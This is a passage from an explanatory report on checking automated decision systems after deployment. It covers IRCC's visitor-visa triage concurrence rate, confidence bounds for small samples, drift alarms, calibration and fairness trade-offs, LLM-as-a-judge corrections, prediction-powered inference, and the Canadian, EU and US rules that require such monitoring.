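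IRCC appears to have published no later concurrence rate and no sampling report for this tool. According to its 2026 briefing note, IRCC updated the China and India models in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries. IRCC (2022) announced that the system had helped process more than a million applications since 2018 and reported how much faster it was, but not how often officers agreed with it. IRCC's current web page about automation states that staff routinely review whether the tools' results are consistent with full human review, but gives no figures. The 99% rate therefore comes from tests on applicants from two countries, using models that IRCC has since replaced or updated.

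### Cases the sample leaves out

IRCC sampled only files that the model had approved, so officers could discover people who shouldn't have got automatic approval, but not people who qualified for it and didn't get it.

Suppose the model approves 400 of 1,000 applications and officers agree with 396 of those approvals, a concurrence rate of 99%. Officers then approve 450 of the remaining 600. They consider 846 people eligible in total, fewer than half of whom got the fast route. The concurrence rate would be 99% regardless of how many of those 600 applications the officers approved.

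IRCC's tools probably send some simple applications to officers unnecessarily. IRCC says its tool for visitor records, which let people already in Canada extend their stay, leaves non-routine cases to officers, who approve most of them. Many of those files may have needed an officer's review, so an approval doesn't prove that the tool sorted the file wrongly. But if the visitor-visa model treats past travel as a sign of a simple case, first-time travellers will wait longer as a group, and no sample of approvals will reveal this.

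A longer wait is much less serious than a refusal, but it can still cause harm. Das and colleagues found that people discussing visitor visas on Reddit often mentioned weddings, job changes and visits from parents, all of which are tied to dates.

The check also treats the officer's judgement as the right answer, although the model learned from officers' past decisions. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary of government documents by the law firm Meurrens Law, software tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those that reliably went with approval or refusal. If officers tend to miss a certain kind of forged bank statement, the model and the reviewer will both approve the file.

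The actual outcome would be whether the visitor kept to the terms of the visa and left on time. IRCC tracks what Nalbandian calls the "adverse behaviour" of people it has admitted, and uses this information to decide whether to change the model. Nalbandian could not establish how it does so. Even complete data would not cover people who never got a visa.

Decisions can meet a quality standard and still have bad outcomes. *Visa Decision Quality Ratings Report* (Nisbet, 2023) presents a quarterly check of visa decisions made by human officers at Immigration New Zealand. Reviewers scored 30 visitor-visa decisions from April to June 2023, and all 30 met the quality standard. Later verification found that five of the 30 applicants had supplied fraudulent documents. The officers had followed a general instruction that, for most of these visas, didn't direct them to review documents, and the reviewers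 judged them against that instruction. Nisbet writes that the decisions would probably have been different if officers had looked at the documents. By the time of the report, the authorities had cancelled three of the visas and taken the holders off their flights.

### What a complete report contains

Nisbet reported the five fraud cases alongside the perfect score so readers could judge how meaningful the score was. A complete calibration sampling report needs this kind of explanation as well as the basic facts about the sample. Only some of these facts are public for the visitor-visa pilot, mostly thanks to Nalbandian.

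| A complete report states | Public information on the visitor-visa pilot |
|---|---|
| The claim, the threshold and when the organisation set them | 99% agreement, no date |
| The period and the number of outputs in it | 2018 to 19 February 2020, no number |
| Which outputs could enter the sample | Tier 1 approvals only |
| How staff drew the sample, and how large it was | Random, 10% a day, no total |
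| Who reviewed the files and what they knew | Visa officers, blind to the model's decision |
| How reviewers settled disagreements | None |
| Results for each group, with counts and margins of error | One overall rate |
| The kinds of error reviewers found | None |
| The versions of the system tested | None |
| What the organisation did about the errors | None |

The New Zealand memo shows that an immigration department can publish much more. Nisbet gives the sample sizes (234 residence decisions and 476 temporary visa decisions), a 90% target and results for each visa type or office. The memo describes common errors and includes margins of error, but centres those margins on the target instead of the measured results. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *The quality management system is designed to support improvement*, Immigration New Zealand draws these samples at random from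 the previous three months' decisions.

The department also reported bad results, including a score of 66.7% for its office in Nuku'alofa, Tonga's capital. Ratings for the whole year were 89.2% for residence visas and 85.6% for temporary ones, both short of the target. Immigration New Zealand's *Visa decision quality ratings report* for the previous quarter had already described the annual target as "unattainable". Readers have more reason to trust the 100% for visitor visas because the same team published the 66.7%, at least as a measure of whether officers followed instructions.

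Nisbet's team also found a problem with random selection that an outsider could not have learned about from the scores. In a separate check at Immigration New Zealand, senior staff look at some decisions before they become final. The random sampling for this check did not seem to work as intended in the newer processing system, and staff had gone back to keeping spreadsheets.

### How banks and lawyers check

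Banks can often use outcomes analysis, such as comparing a model's predicted default rate with the actual rate. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that sent the April guidance to bank supervisors, replaced guidance from 2011.

The guidance mentions back-testing as one form of outcomes analysis but doesn't define it. The term usually means comparing a model's forecasts for a past period with the results from that period. For example, a bank's trading model might estimate a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days. If the bank's losses exceeded that estimate ten times in 250 days, the model almost certainly underestimates the risk.

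A bank that finds persistent deviations beyond its own thresholds may need to adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one. The regulators also say that when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgement. IRCC's check does not evaluate its experts' judgement, because it uses that judgement as the standard.

Outcomes take time, however. A bank may wait years to learn whether a mortgage was a good risk, and by then it may have replaced the model. It also doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, a gap much like IRCC's.

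The guidance is also a fairly weak source of obligations. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announces the regulators' plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

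Lawyers have a method for the cases a system discards. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software sorts out the documents that are probably irrelevant, and lawyers then read a random sample of this discard pile to estimate what the search missed. They call this an elusion test. If the sample has an elusion rate of $e$ (the share of its documents that turn out to be relevant), the discard pile contains $D$ documents and the search found $F$ relevant ones, then the share of all relevant documents that the search found, known as recall, is approximately

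$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{F + eD}$$

Suppose lawyers read 1,500 documents from a discard pile of 900,000 and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. The pile then contains about 9,000 relevant documents. If the search found 21,000, its recall is 70%, which may be acceptable. If it found only 3,000, its recall is 25%. The elusion rate is 1% in both cases, so lawyers who report only that figure can make a poor search look good.

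IRCC could do something similar with visitor visas by mixing files from all three tiers, removing the tier labels and asking experienced officers which files were routine. The share of routine files in Tiers 2 and 3 would show how many people the model sends to slower review unnecessarily, and IRCC could compare that share between nationalities or between first-time and returning visitors. This would take some officer time. Publishing officers' approval rates for each tier would be an easier start. The department had calculated those rates up to at least 28 January 2020, according to Meurrens Law.

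Britain's immigration inspectors recommended checks of this general kind in *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*. They said managers should extend their quality checks to all processes, with a focus on "routing and decision quality", where routing means deciding which applications go where.

An elusion test wouldn't solve the problem of officers' judgement, because it also relies on lawyers' judgement of what is relevant. An organisation that wants to detect both wrongful approvals and wrongful delays, and has reason to doubt its own staff, needs to sample every kind of output and follow up real outcomes wherever it can.

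### Choices that flatter a result

An organisation can raise its concurrence rate without improving its system or acting dishonestly. Some of the choices that raise the rate look like reasonable routine administration.

Leaving out hard cases can skew a calibration sample. IRCC excluded incomplete and low-quality applications from the data it used to train the visitor-visa models, which is common practice. If a department filtered its calibration sample the same way, it would remove some of the files on which the tool is most likely to fail. The ICO asks organisations to include rare and unusual cases when they test their labelling, and that advice makes sense for calibration samples too.

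A sample can also leave out small groups for practical reasons. Immigration New Zealand samples a visa type only if officers decide at least 12 applications a month. It partly makes up for this by reviewing new visa types separately, for example by checking the first ten decisions.

Reviewers who can see the system's decision will probably agree with it more often, especially when they are busy and the file looks fine at first glance. This could affect the quality check on IRCC's tools for work permit applicants already in Canada, because officers can normally see how the tool sorted each application. In its impact assessment, IRCC doesn't mention hiding the tool's result from the officers who do the check. If the check isn't blind, a high concurrence rate may partly measure how much officers trust the tool.

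The most obvious way to make results look better is to change the threshold after seeing them. A department that promised 98% and measured 96% can lower the threshold to 95%. Changing what counts as an error has the same effect and is harder to notice. In the New Zealand memo, reviewers marked down 21 of 60 decisions on an employer-sponsored work visa because there was no job description. From July 2023, officers had to check for one only if the processing system required it. Nisbet told managers to expect higher scores, partly because of this change. The new rule may well be sensible, but someone who saw only a chart of the scores would probably conclude that officers had become more careful. Reviewers could avoid this confusion by scoring one quarter's files under both rules.

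Organisations can also keep quoting results for a version they no longer use. Das and colleagues report that the experts who reviewed the visitor-visa pilot's models in 2018 endorsed retraining them every three months, though Nalbandian could not find out how often IRCC did so. If IRCC followed that advice, the 99% is an average over several versions, and a poor one could have gone unnoticed. Reporting each version's results separately would solve this, provided the system's log records which version handled each file.

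An organisation can test repeatedly and report only the last attempt. The ICO expects organisations to retrain a system after accuracy testing and then test it on new data, which is good engineering. But if a system passes on the fourth try, readers need to know about the three failures, because a system that falls slightly short will eventually pass by luck if it is tested enough times.

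## How much can a sample prove?

The size of a calibration sample limits what the sample can establish about a system's error rate. In an invented example, a city uses software to decide applications for a heating grant. The tool approves or refuses the straightforward applications and leaves the harder ones to staff. According to its documentation, at most 1% of its decisions are wrong. Every month, reviewers draw 300 of the tool's decisions at random and decide the same cases themselves, without knowing what the tool decided. The example assumes, for now, that the reviewers are always right.

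### Testing the 1% claim

Suppose the reviewers find no errors in the first month. The tool may still make some. If it gets a share $p$ of its decisions wrong, the chance that 300 random cases contain no error is $(1-p)^{300}$. For a tool that is wrong 1% of the time this chance is about 4.9%, and for worse tools it is smaller. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

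$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The bound is just under 1%, so a clean sample of 300 is barely enough to support the claim. For a clean sample, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, which here gives 3/300, or 1%.

Now suppose the reviewers find three errors. The measured rate is 1%, exactly what the documents allow, so the sample doesn't contradict the city's claim, but it doesn't confirm it either. The 95% interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples, runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The true rate could be a fifth of the documented limit or almost three times the limit. This interval allows for error on both sides. The one-sided bound used for the clean sample would be about 2.6%, which is still far too high to confirm the claim.

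These figures come from exact calculations. The usual textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives a range from −0.1% to 2.1% for three errors in 300, but an error rate can't be negative. For a sample with no errors, the formula gives a range of zero width, which would mean that 300 cases had proved the tool perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred cases. When errors are rare, the formula is unreliable even with 300 cases.

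A sample's precision depends much more on the number of cases than on the share of all decisions they make up. A sample of 300 estimates the error rate among 300,000 decisions almost as precisely as among 3,000. A promise to check "10% of files" therefore gives readers little idea of the precision unless the report also states the number of files. Results need counts too, because one error in 100 cases is an error rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 5.4%.

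To confirm the 1% limit despite a few errors, the city needs a larger sample:

| Errors found | Cases needed for a 95% upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Whoever runs the test has to choose the sample size before starting, because adding cases until the results are good enough is another way of testing until the tool passes.

Good tools can also fail a test on a small sample. A tool that is wrong 0.5% of the time, half the documented rate, has a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases. With 2,000 cases, the city could allow up to 12 errors, and the same tool would pass about 79% of the time. Failing to confirm a claim on 300 cases is therefore weak evidence against it.

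A sample proves less about small groups. Suppose 15 of the 300 sampled cases come from applicants with disabilities, and the tool got all of them right. The upper bound on the error rate for that group is 18%. If the tool were actually wrong about one in ten of these applicants, 15 cases would contain no error about a fifth of the time. The overall error rate would hardly change, since the group makes up only 5% of the sample. To support the 1% claim for this group as well, reviewers would need about 300 of its cases, so they may have to draw extra ones.

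### What would agreement look like without the tool?

As with the visitor-visa tool, a high concurrence rate is easier to reach when reviewers approve most applicants anyway. Suppose the grant tool decides 10,000 applications, of which the reviewers would approve 9,800. Software that simply approved everyone would have a concurrence rate of 98%. A tool with 99% is better, but the extra point is compatible with quite different behaviour:

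| | Approves everyone | Lenient tool | Strict tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants refused (of 200) | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Eligible applicants refused (of 9,800) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Concurrence rate | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Both tools meet the documented limit of 1%, but the lenient one costs the city some money, while the strict one denies 50 households help with their heating.

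The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) recommends two measures that show the difference. Precision is the share of the cases a system picks out that are correct. Recall, the measure from the lawyers' document searches, is the share of the cases it should pick out that it finds. If the tool's job is to pick out ineligible applicants, the lenient tool has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, and the strict tool has 75% on both. Which tool is better depends on whether a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment, which the city should decide before it sees the results.

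A random sample of 300 would contain only about six ineligible applicants. If the tool correctly refused all six, its recall could still be as low as 61%. The concurrence rate would look precise because the sample is mostly easy approvals, but very few of the cases would help distinguish a good tool from software that approves everyone. Reviewers would need a separate sample of refusals to learn how many were wrong.

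### Alarms for drift

One good sample doesn't show that the tool will still work next year. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of change, all of which could affect the grant tool. In covariate shift, the cases change but the right answer for each kind of case stays the same, for example when more self-employed people apply. In label shift, one answer becomes more common, for example when a recession makes more applicants eligible. In concept drift, the right answer for the same application changes, for example when the city lowers the income limit but nobody updates the software.

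Software can detect some of this without human help by comparing this month's applications with last year's. But a change in the applications may be harmless, and the comparison can miss a change in the income limit because the applications may look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for changes in the data and for a drop in performance. The performance test compares the drop with a tolerance chosen in advance, which requires correct answers for recent cases. Methods that work without these answers rely on assumptions instead. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that looks for disagreement between plausible models. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied between runs.

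With monthly samples, the city can set an alarm at a fixed number of errors. An alarm at seven errors in 300 would go off in about 3% of months if the true rate were 1%, and in about 80% if it were 3%. Over twelve months, however, a tool that stays at 1% has about a one in three chance of setting it off at least once. Moving the alarm trades one kind of mistake for the other:

| Alarm at | Monthly chance if 1% are wrong | If 2% are wrong | If 3% are wrong | Chance of a false alarm in a year at 1% |
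|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 18% | 72% | 95% | 91% |
| 7 errors | 3% | 39% | 80% | 33% |
| 9 errors | 0.4% | 15% | 55% | 4% |

None of these settings is good at catching a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2% without many false alarms. Combining three months of samples helps, since an alarm at 15 errors in 900 cases would catch a doubling about 79% of the time, with a 15% chance of a false alarm per year. But the city might then wait a whole quarter to learn of a sudden failure, so it might sensibly run both alarms, with a high threshold for the monthly one.

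The right balance depends on the potential harm. The ICO expects organisations to monitor more often when a wrong output does more damage, and to document the thresholds at which they will consider retraining. Here, a false alarm means a few days of extra checking for the city, which seems worthwhile to avoid refusing people heating grants by mistake. Many systems have no such monitoring plan. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

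### Checking probabilities

So far the reviewers have checked yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the tool also gives each of the harder applications a score estimating the probability that the applicant is eligible, and staff decide these applications without seeing the score. The city can then test score calibration, meaning whether about 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 turn out to be eligible.

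The basic tool is a reliability table, which groups cases into bins by score and compares the score with what happened. For 1,000 applications it might look like this:

| Score | Applications | Share found eligible | Gap | Gap × share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | | **0.057** |

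The tool is overconfident about likely applicants and slightly too pessimistic about unlikely ones. A chart of the same numbers is called a reliability diagram. The total in the last column is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|p_k - q_k| = 0.057$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of cases in bin $k$, $p_k$ is the score and $q_k$ is the observed share.

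Some of this error is due to chance. The gaps in the two upper bins are about three standard errors wide, so they are probably real, but the gap in the lowest bin is only about one and a half. Even a perfectly calibrated tool would have an ECE of roughly 0.017 on a sample like this one, because random gaps in either direction add to the total.

The choice of bins also affects the result. As *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains, more bins mean fewer cases in each, so the observed shares become noisier. With fewer bins, overconfidence and underconfidence inside a wide bin can cancel out. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned measures in general as biased and very sensitive to such choices. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points to more stable alternatives that fit a curve to the results by a fixed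 rule. Readers can't properly judge a developer's reported ECE without knowing the bins and the number of cases in each.

The Brier score is another common measure. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for eligible and 0 for not, so lower is better. The 1,000 applications have a Brier score of 0.181. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how to split it into three parts:

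$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability: } 0.004} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution: } 0.039} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty: } 0.217}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the overall share of eligible applicants, here 0.683. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is the credit for separating likely from unlikely applicants, and uncertainty depends only on how mixed the applicants are.

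The split also shows how useless a calibrated score can be. If the tool gave every applicant a score of 0.683, its ECE on these applications would be zero. But it would have no resolution, and its Brier score would be 0.217, worse than the miscalibrated tool's. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) correctly describes a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration, but a perfectly calibrated score can still have a fairly high Brier score.

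### Calibrated scores with unequal errors

A score can also be informative and calibrated for every group and still lead to more wrong refusals in one group than in another. Suppose the city decides to approve everyone with a score of 0.8 and refuse everyone with a score of 0.2. In each of two neighbourhoods, the scores are exactly right:

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scored 0.8 (of whom eligible) | 500 (400) | 200 (160) |
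| Applicants scored 0.2 (of whom eligible) | 500 (100) | 800 (160) |
| All eligible applicants | 500 | 320 |
| Eligible applicants refused | 100 (20%) | 160 (50%) |
| Ineligible applicants approved | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

An eligible person in neighbourhood B is two and a half times as likely to be refused, although a score of 0.2 means the same thing in both places.

This kind of conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates a criminal defendant's chance of being arrested again. Critics found that it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants, while its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is nearly unavoidable. They considered three conditions: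 calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' positive cases, and equal average scores for their negative cases. The last two generalise equal error rates. A scoring system can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate (share of positive cases).

A short calculation shows why. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $y$ the average score of its eligible members and $x$ that of its ineligible members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

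$$(1-b)\,x + b\,y = b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, when the tool predicts every case correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, so allowing small differences doesn't remove the problem.

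*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) replies that calibration can apply to the scores while equal error rates apply to the decisions based on them, and reports that this removed the error-rate imbalances in COMPAS classifications. This makes the two compatible, but it can leave many people worse off. In the example, the city could refuse about a third of neighbourhood A's high scorers at random and approve 8% of neighbourhood B's low scorers at random. Wrong refusals would then be 46% in both places, and wrong approvals about 14%. Eligible people in B would be only slightly better off, and many in A would lose a grant they should have received.

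A developer can therefore truthfully report equal calibration, leave out the error rates, and give a misleadingly favourable account of how the system treats people. Readers need the calibration figures, error rates and base rates for each group. They can then also see whether an inequality comes mainly from the tool or from the difference in base rates. A sample cannot settle which kind of equality matters more, because that is a moral question.

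### When the reviewer makes mistakes

A claim as strict as a 1% error rate depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers are always right. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct decisions, a perfect tool will appear to make about three errors in 300 decisions.

The problem is larger with AI reviewers, meaning language models that check another system's outputs. They cost much less than people, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, criticise the common practice of simply reporting the share of outputs they accept. Two numbers describe such a reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of correct decisions it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong decisions it rejects. If both are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test recovers the true rate of correct decisions:

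$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Lee and colleagues use a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as an illustration. A reviewer with those values accepts 90% of a tool's correct decisions and mistakenly accepts 30% of its wrong ones. If the grant tool is right 95% of the time, the reviewer accepts 87% of its decisions overall. The formula corrects this to (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.95, the true rate. The uncorrected figure understates this tool's accuracy, but with the same reviewer it would overstate the accuracy of any tool that is right less than 75% of the time.

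The correction works less well for testing a 1% limit. This reviewer would accept 89.4% of decisions from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time and 88.2% from one that is wrong 3% of the time. The city would have to detect that 1.2-point difference, and it knows the reviewer's sensitivity only from a sample that people have labelled. With 200 correct decisions in that sample, uncertainty about the sensitivity alone gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about seven points either way. Having the AI check more files wouldn't reduce this margin.

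When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the reviewer is hardly better than guessing, and the formula's small denominator magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI reviewers on exam-style questions answered by two language models. On biology questions, the denominator for one reviewer was 0.38 with one model's answers but only 0.09 with the other's, which would magnify errors about elevenfold. In one of the severe failures, applying the sensitivity and specificity measured on one model to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

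This matters for monitoring if the AI reviewer's accuracy is measured once and the figures are reused whenever the developer updates the tool. Lee and colleagues present reuse as a strength of the correction, since it stays unbiased even when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. The two results are consistent, because reuse works if the reviewer's error rates depend only on whether a decision is right, and fails if a new version makes mistakes that are harder to notice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports the accuracy figures behind its own correction. A language model classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper uses these error rates to correct the totals, and acknowledges the assumption that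 they hold for all the pairs.

Several AI reviewers provide less evidence than the same number of independent reviewers, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item in the whole set. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. If the tool under review is a language model, unanimous approval from a panel of similar models may partly reflect shared mistakes.

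### Combining a few human reviews with many AI reviews

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use AI reviews without trusting them. The AI reviews a large number of outputs, people review a small random sample of them, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the AI's overall figure:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i}_{\text{AI reviews of many cases}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)}_{\text{human minus AI on a few cases}}$$

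where $s$ is 1 if a person judges the decision correct and 0 if not, and $\tilde{s}$ is the AI's verdict. Suppose the AI accepts 94% of 10,000 of the grant tool's decisions. On a further 300 that people also review, people accept 98% and the AI 93.5%. The AI is too strict by 4.5 points, so the estimate is 98.5%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average even if the AI is badly biased. A refined version gives the AI's verdicts less weight when they are poor, so at worst the estimate is about as precise as one from the human reviews alone. The method still needs human reviews of the system being tested, and Lee and colleagues found that such methods can become biased if the human-reviewed cases differ from the rest. Choosing those cases at random from the current month avoids this.

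The savings are limited, though. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the AI reviewer is no more accurate than the system it checks, no unbiased correction method can cut the number of human reviews by more than half. In general, the reviews are worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and AI verdicts. For a tool that is right 99% of the time, the AI reviewer from the earlier example has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.04. Even with unlimited AI reviews, 300 human reviews would then be worth only about 312.

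High agreement between the AI and human reviewers doesn't solve this. Because of the baseline problem, an AI that accepted every decision of this tool would agree with people 99% of the time and contribute nothing. Dorner and colleagues also tested real models and found that savings above half were rare and occurred mainly when a strong model judged a much weaker one. That exception could matter for governments, because many public tools are simple and a current language model may well be more accurate than the tool on some decisions.

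Before paying human reviewers, an organisation can estimate how much labelling the AI's predictions would save. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs. If the predictions carry no information, the formulas give the ordinary sample size. Treating AI labels as if they were true produces too many false findings, according to the same paper. For a pass-or-fail limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a test that accounts for uncertainty about the AI reviewer's error rates.

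### Monitoring with few human reviews

Organisations that monitor AI systems want more help choosing among such methods. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance.

One approach is to send people the cases where an error is most likely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides cases into groups and, within each group, favours those on which the model seems unsure. Cases with a higher chance of selection count for less in the estimate, which keeps it unbiased. On a private data set with an error rate of 0.44%, the estimate's average squared error was about six times smaller with 500 cases chosen this way than with 500 random ones. It was about nine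 times smaller with 100 cases from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but only 1.4 times smaller on a set of credit defaults, where errors were common. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines this idea with AI reviews by choosing both which cases people should label and which AI models should examine each case.

A sample that focuses on low-confidence decisions can miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Suppose the grant tool has low confidence in 1,000 of 10,000 decisions. Reviewers check 200 of these and only 100 of the other 9,000, and find no errors among the 100. The tool could still be wrong on almost 3% of those 9,000, or about 270 applications. Such a sample may give the best single estimate of the error rate, but it is a poor guarantee that the rate is below 1%. An auditor who suspects high-confidence errors would do better with a simple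 random sample.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, designed an alarm for repeated checks that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts. At each step, people label one case and an AI labels 15 others. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the system's average error since launch and raises the alarm when this bound exceeds the sum of the error rate before launch, a margin for uncertainty and a tolerance chosen in advance.

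In a test on a question-answering model, the researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with 530 for a version that used only the human labels. The alarm came sooner when the AI labels were more accurate, after an average of 450 steps with the best labeller and 509 with the worst. In an image test, a method without human labels never raised the alarm in the period studied.

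The guarantee is valuable because the simple monthly alarm at seven errors gives a false alarm in about a third of years. But the default setting still allows a 25% chance of a false alarm, and the alarm came more than 200 human labels after the system had passed the limit. Because the method averages over all time since launch, it also reacts more slowly the longer a system has worked well. If the grant tool were wrong 1% of the time for a year and then 3%, its average error would take another year to reach 2%. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting decline, and they mention other methods that look for sudden decline. A fresh monthly count would be more useful to a city deciding on heating grants before winter.

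## Who requires these documents, and how are they used as evidence?

Several governments now require organisations to assess an automated decision system before they use it. Fewer require them to measure how the system performs afterwards, and none of the regimes in this table sets an error rate at which organisations must stop using the system.

| Regime | Who has the duties | Main duties start | Measured performance after release |
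|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | April 2020 for new systems | Required, by a method the department chooses |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for most decisions about people | Required, by a method the developer chooses |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | April 2026 | Required, with human review where feasible |
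| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Larger businesses | 2026 to 2028, in stages | Not required |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | January 2026 | Incident reports only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful AI models | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports only |

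### Canada's federal departments

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the duties on one senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. That official must publish the AIA before launch, set up processes to monitor the system's outcomes "on a scheduled basis", and publish information on how effective and efficient the system is.

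The text specifies no numbers, so a department chooses its own sample size, reference decision and threshold, and could even monitor outcomes without drawing a sample. It could probably also leave out the concurrence rate and meet the publication duty with figures on processing speed, which IRCC has published for visitor visas.

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring and more accountability for senior officials among the improvements. A draft from the previous autumn, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), gives more detail. Under the draft, departments would test systems for accuracy as well as bias before launch. They would also record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system,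 and use these records and the monitoring results to correct problems.

The same draft would require the responsible official to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair, effective and compliant. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the aim was to verify compliance as well as increase it. Some version of this duty seems to have been kept, because the Secretariat now refers departments to two reporting requirements, up from one in the 2023 text. But the draft required the summary before launch, when a department has no results from real use to include.

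Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems developed or bought before 24 June 2025 into compliance, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework, gives the same deadline.

The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, whose tax decisions affect almost every adult. The directive applies to systems from before April 2020 only if a department significantly modifies them. Under the guide, adding a new group of clients is a significant modification, but retraining that leaves a model's analytical capabilities and functioning much the same is not. Such retraining can still change who gets approved, so a department that relies on this exception needs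 monitoring that can detect those changes.

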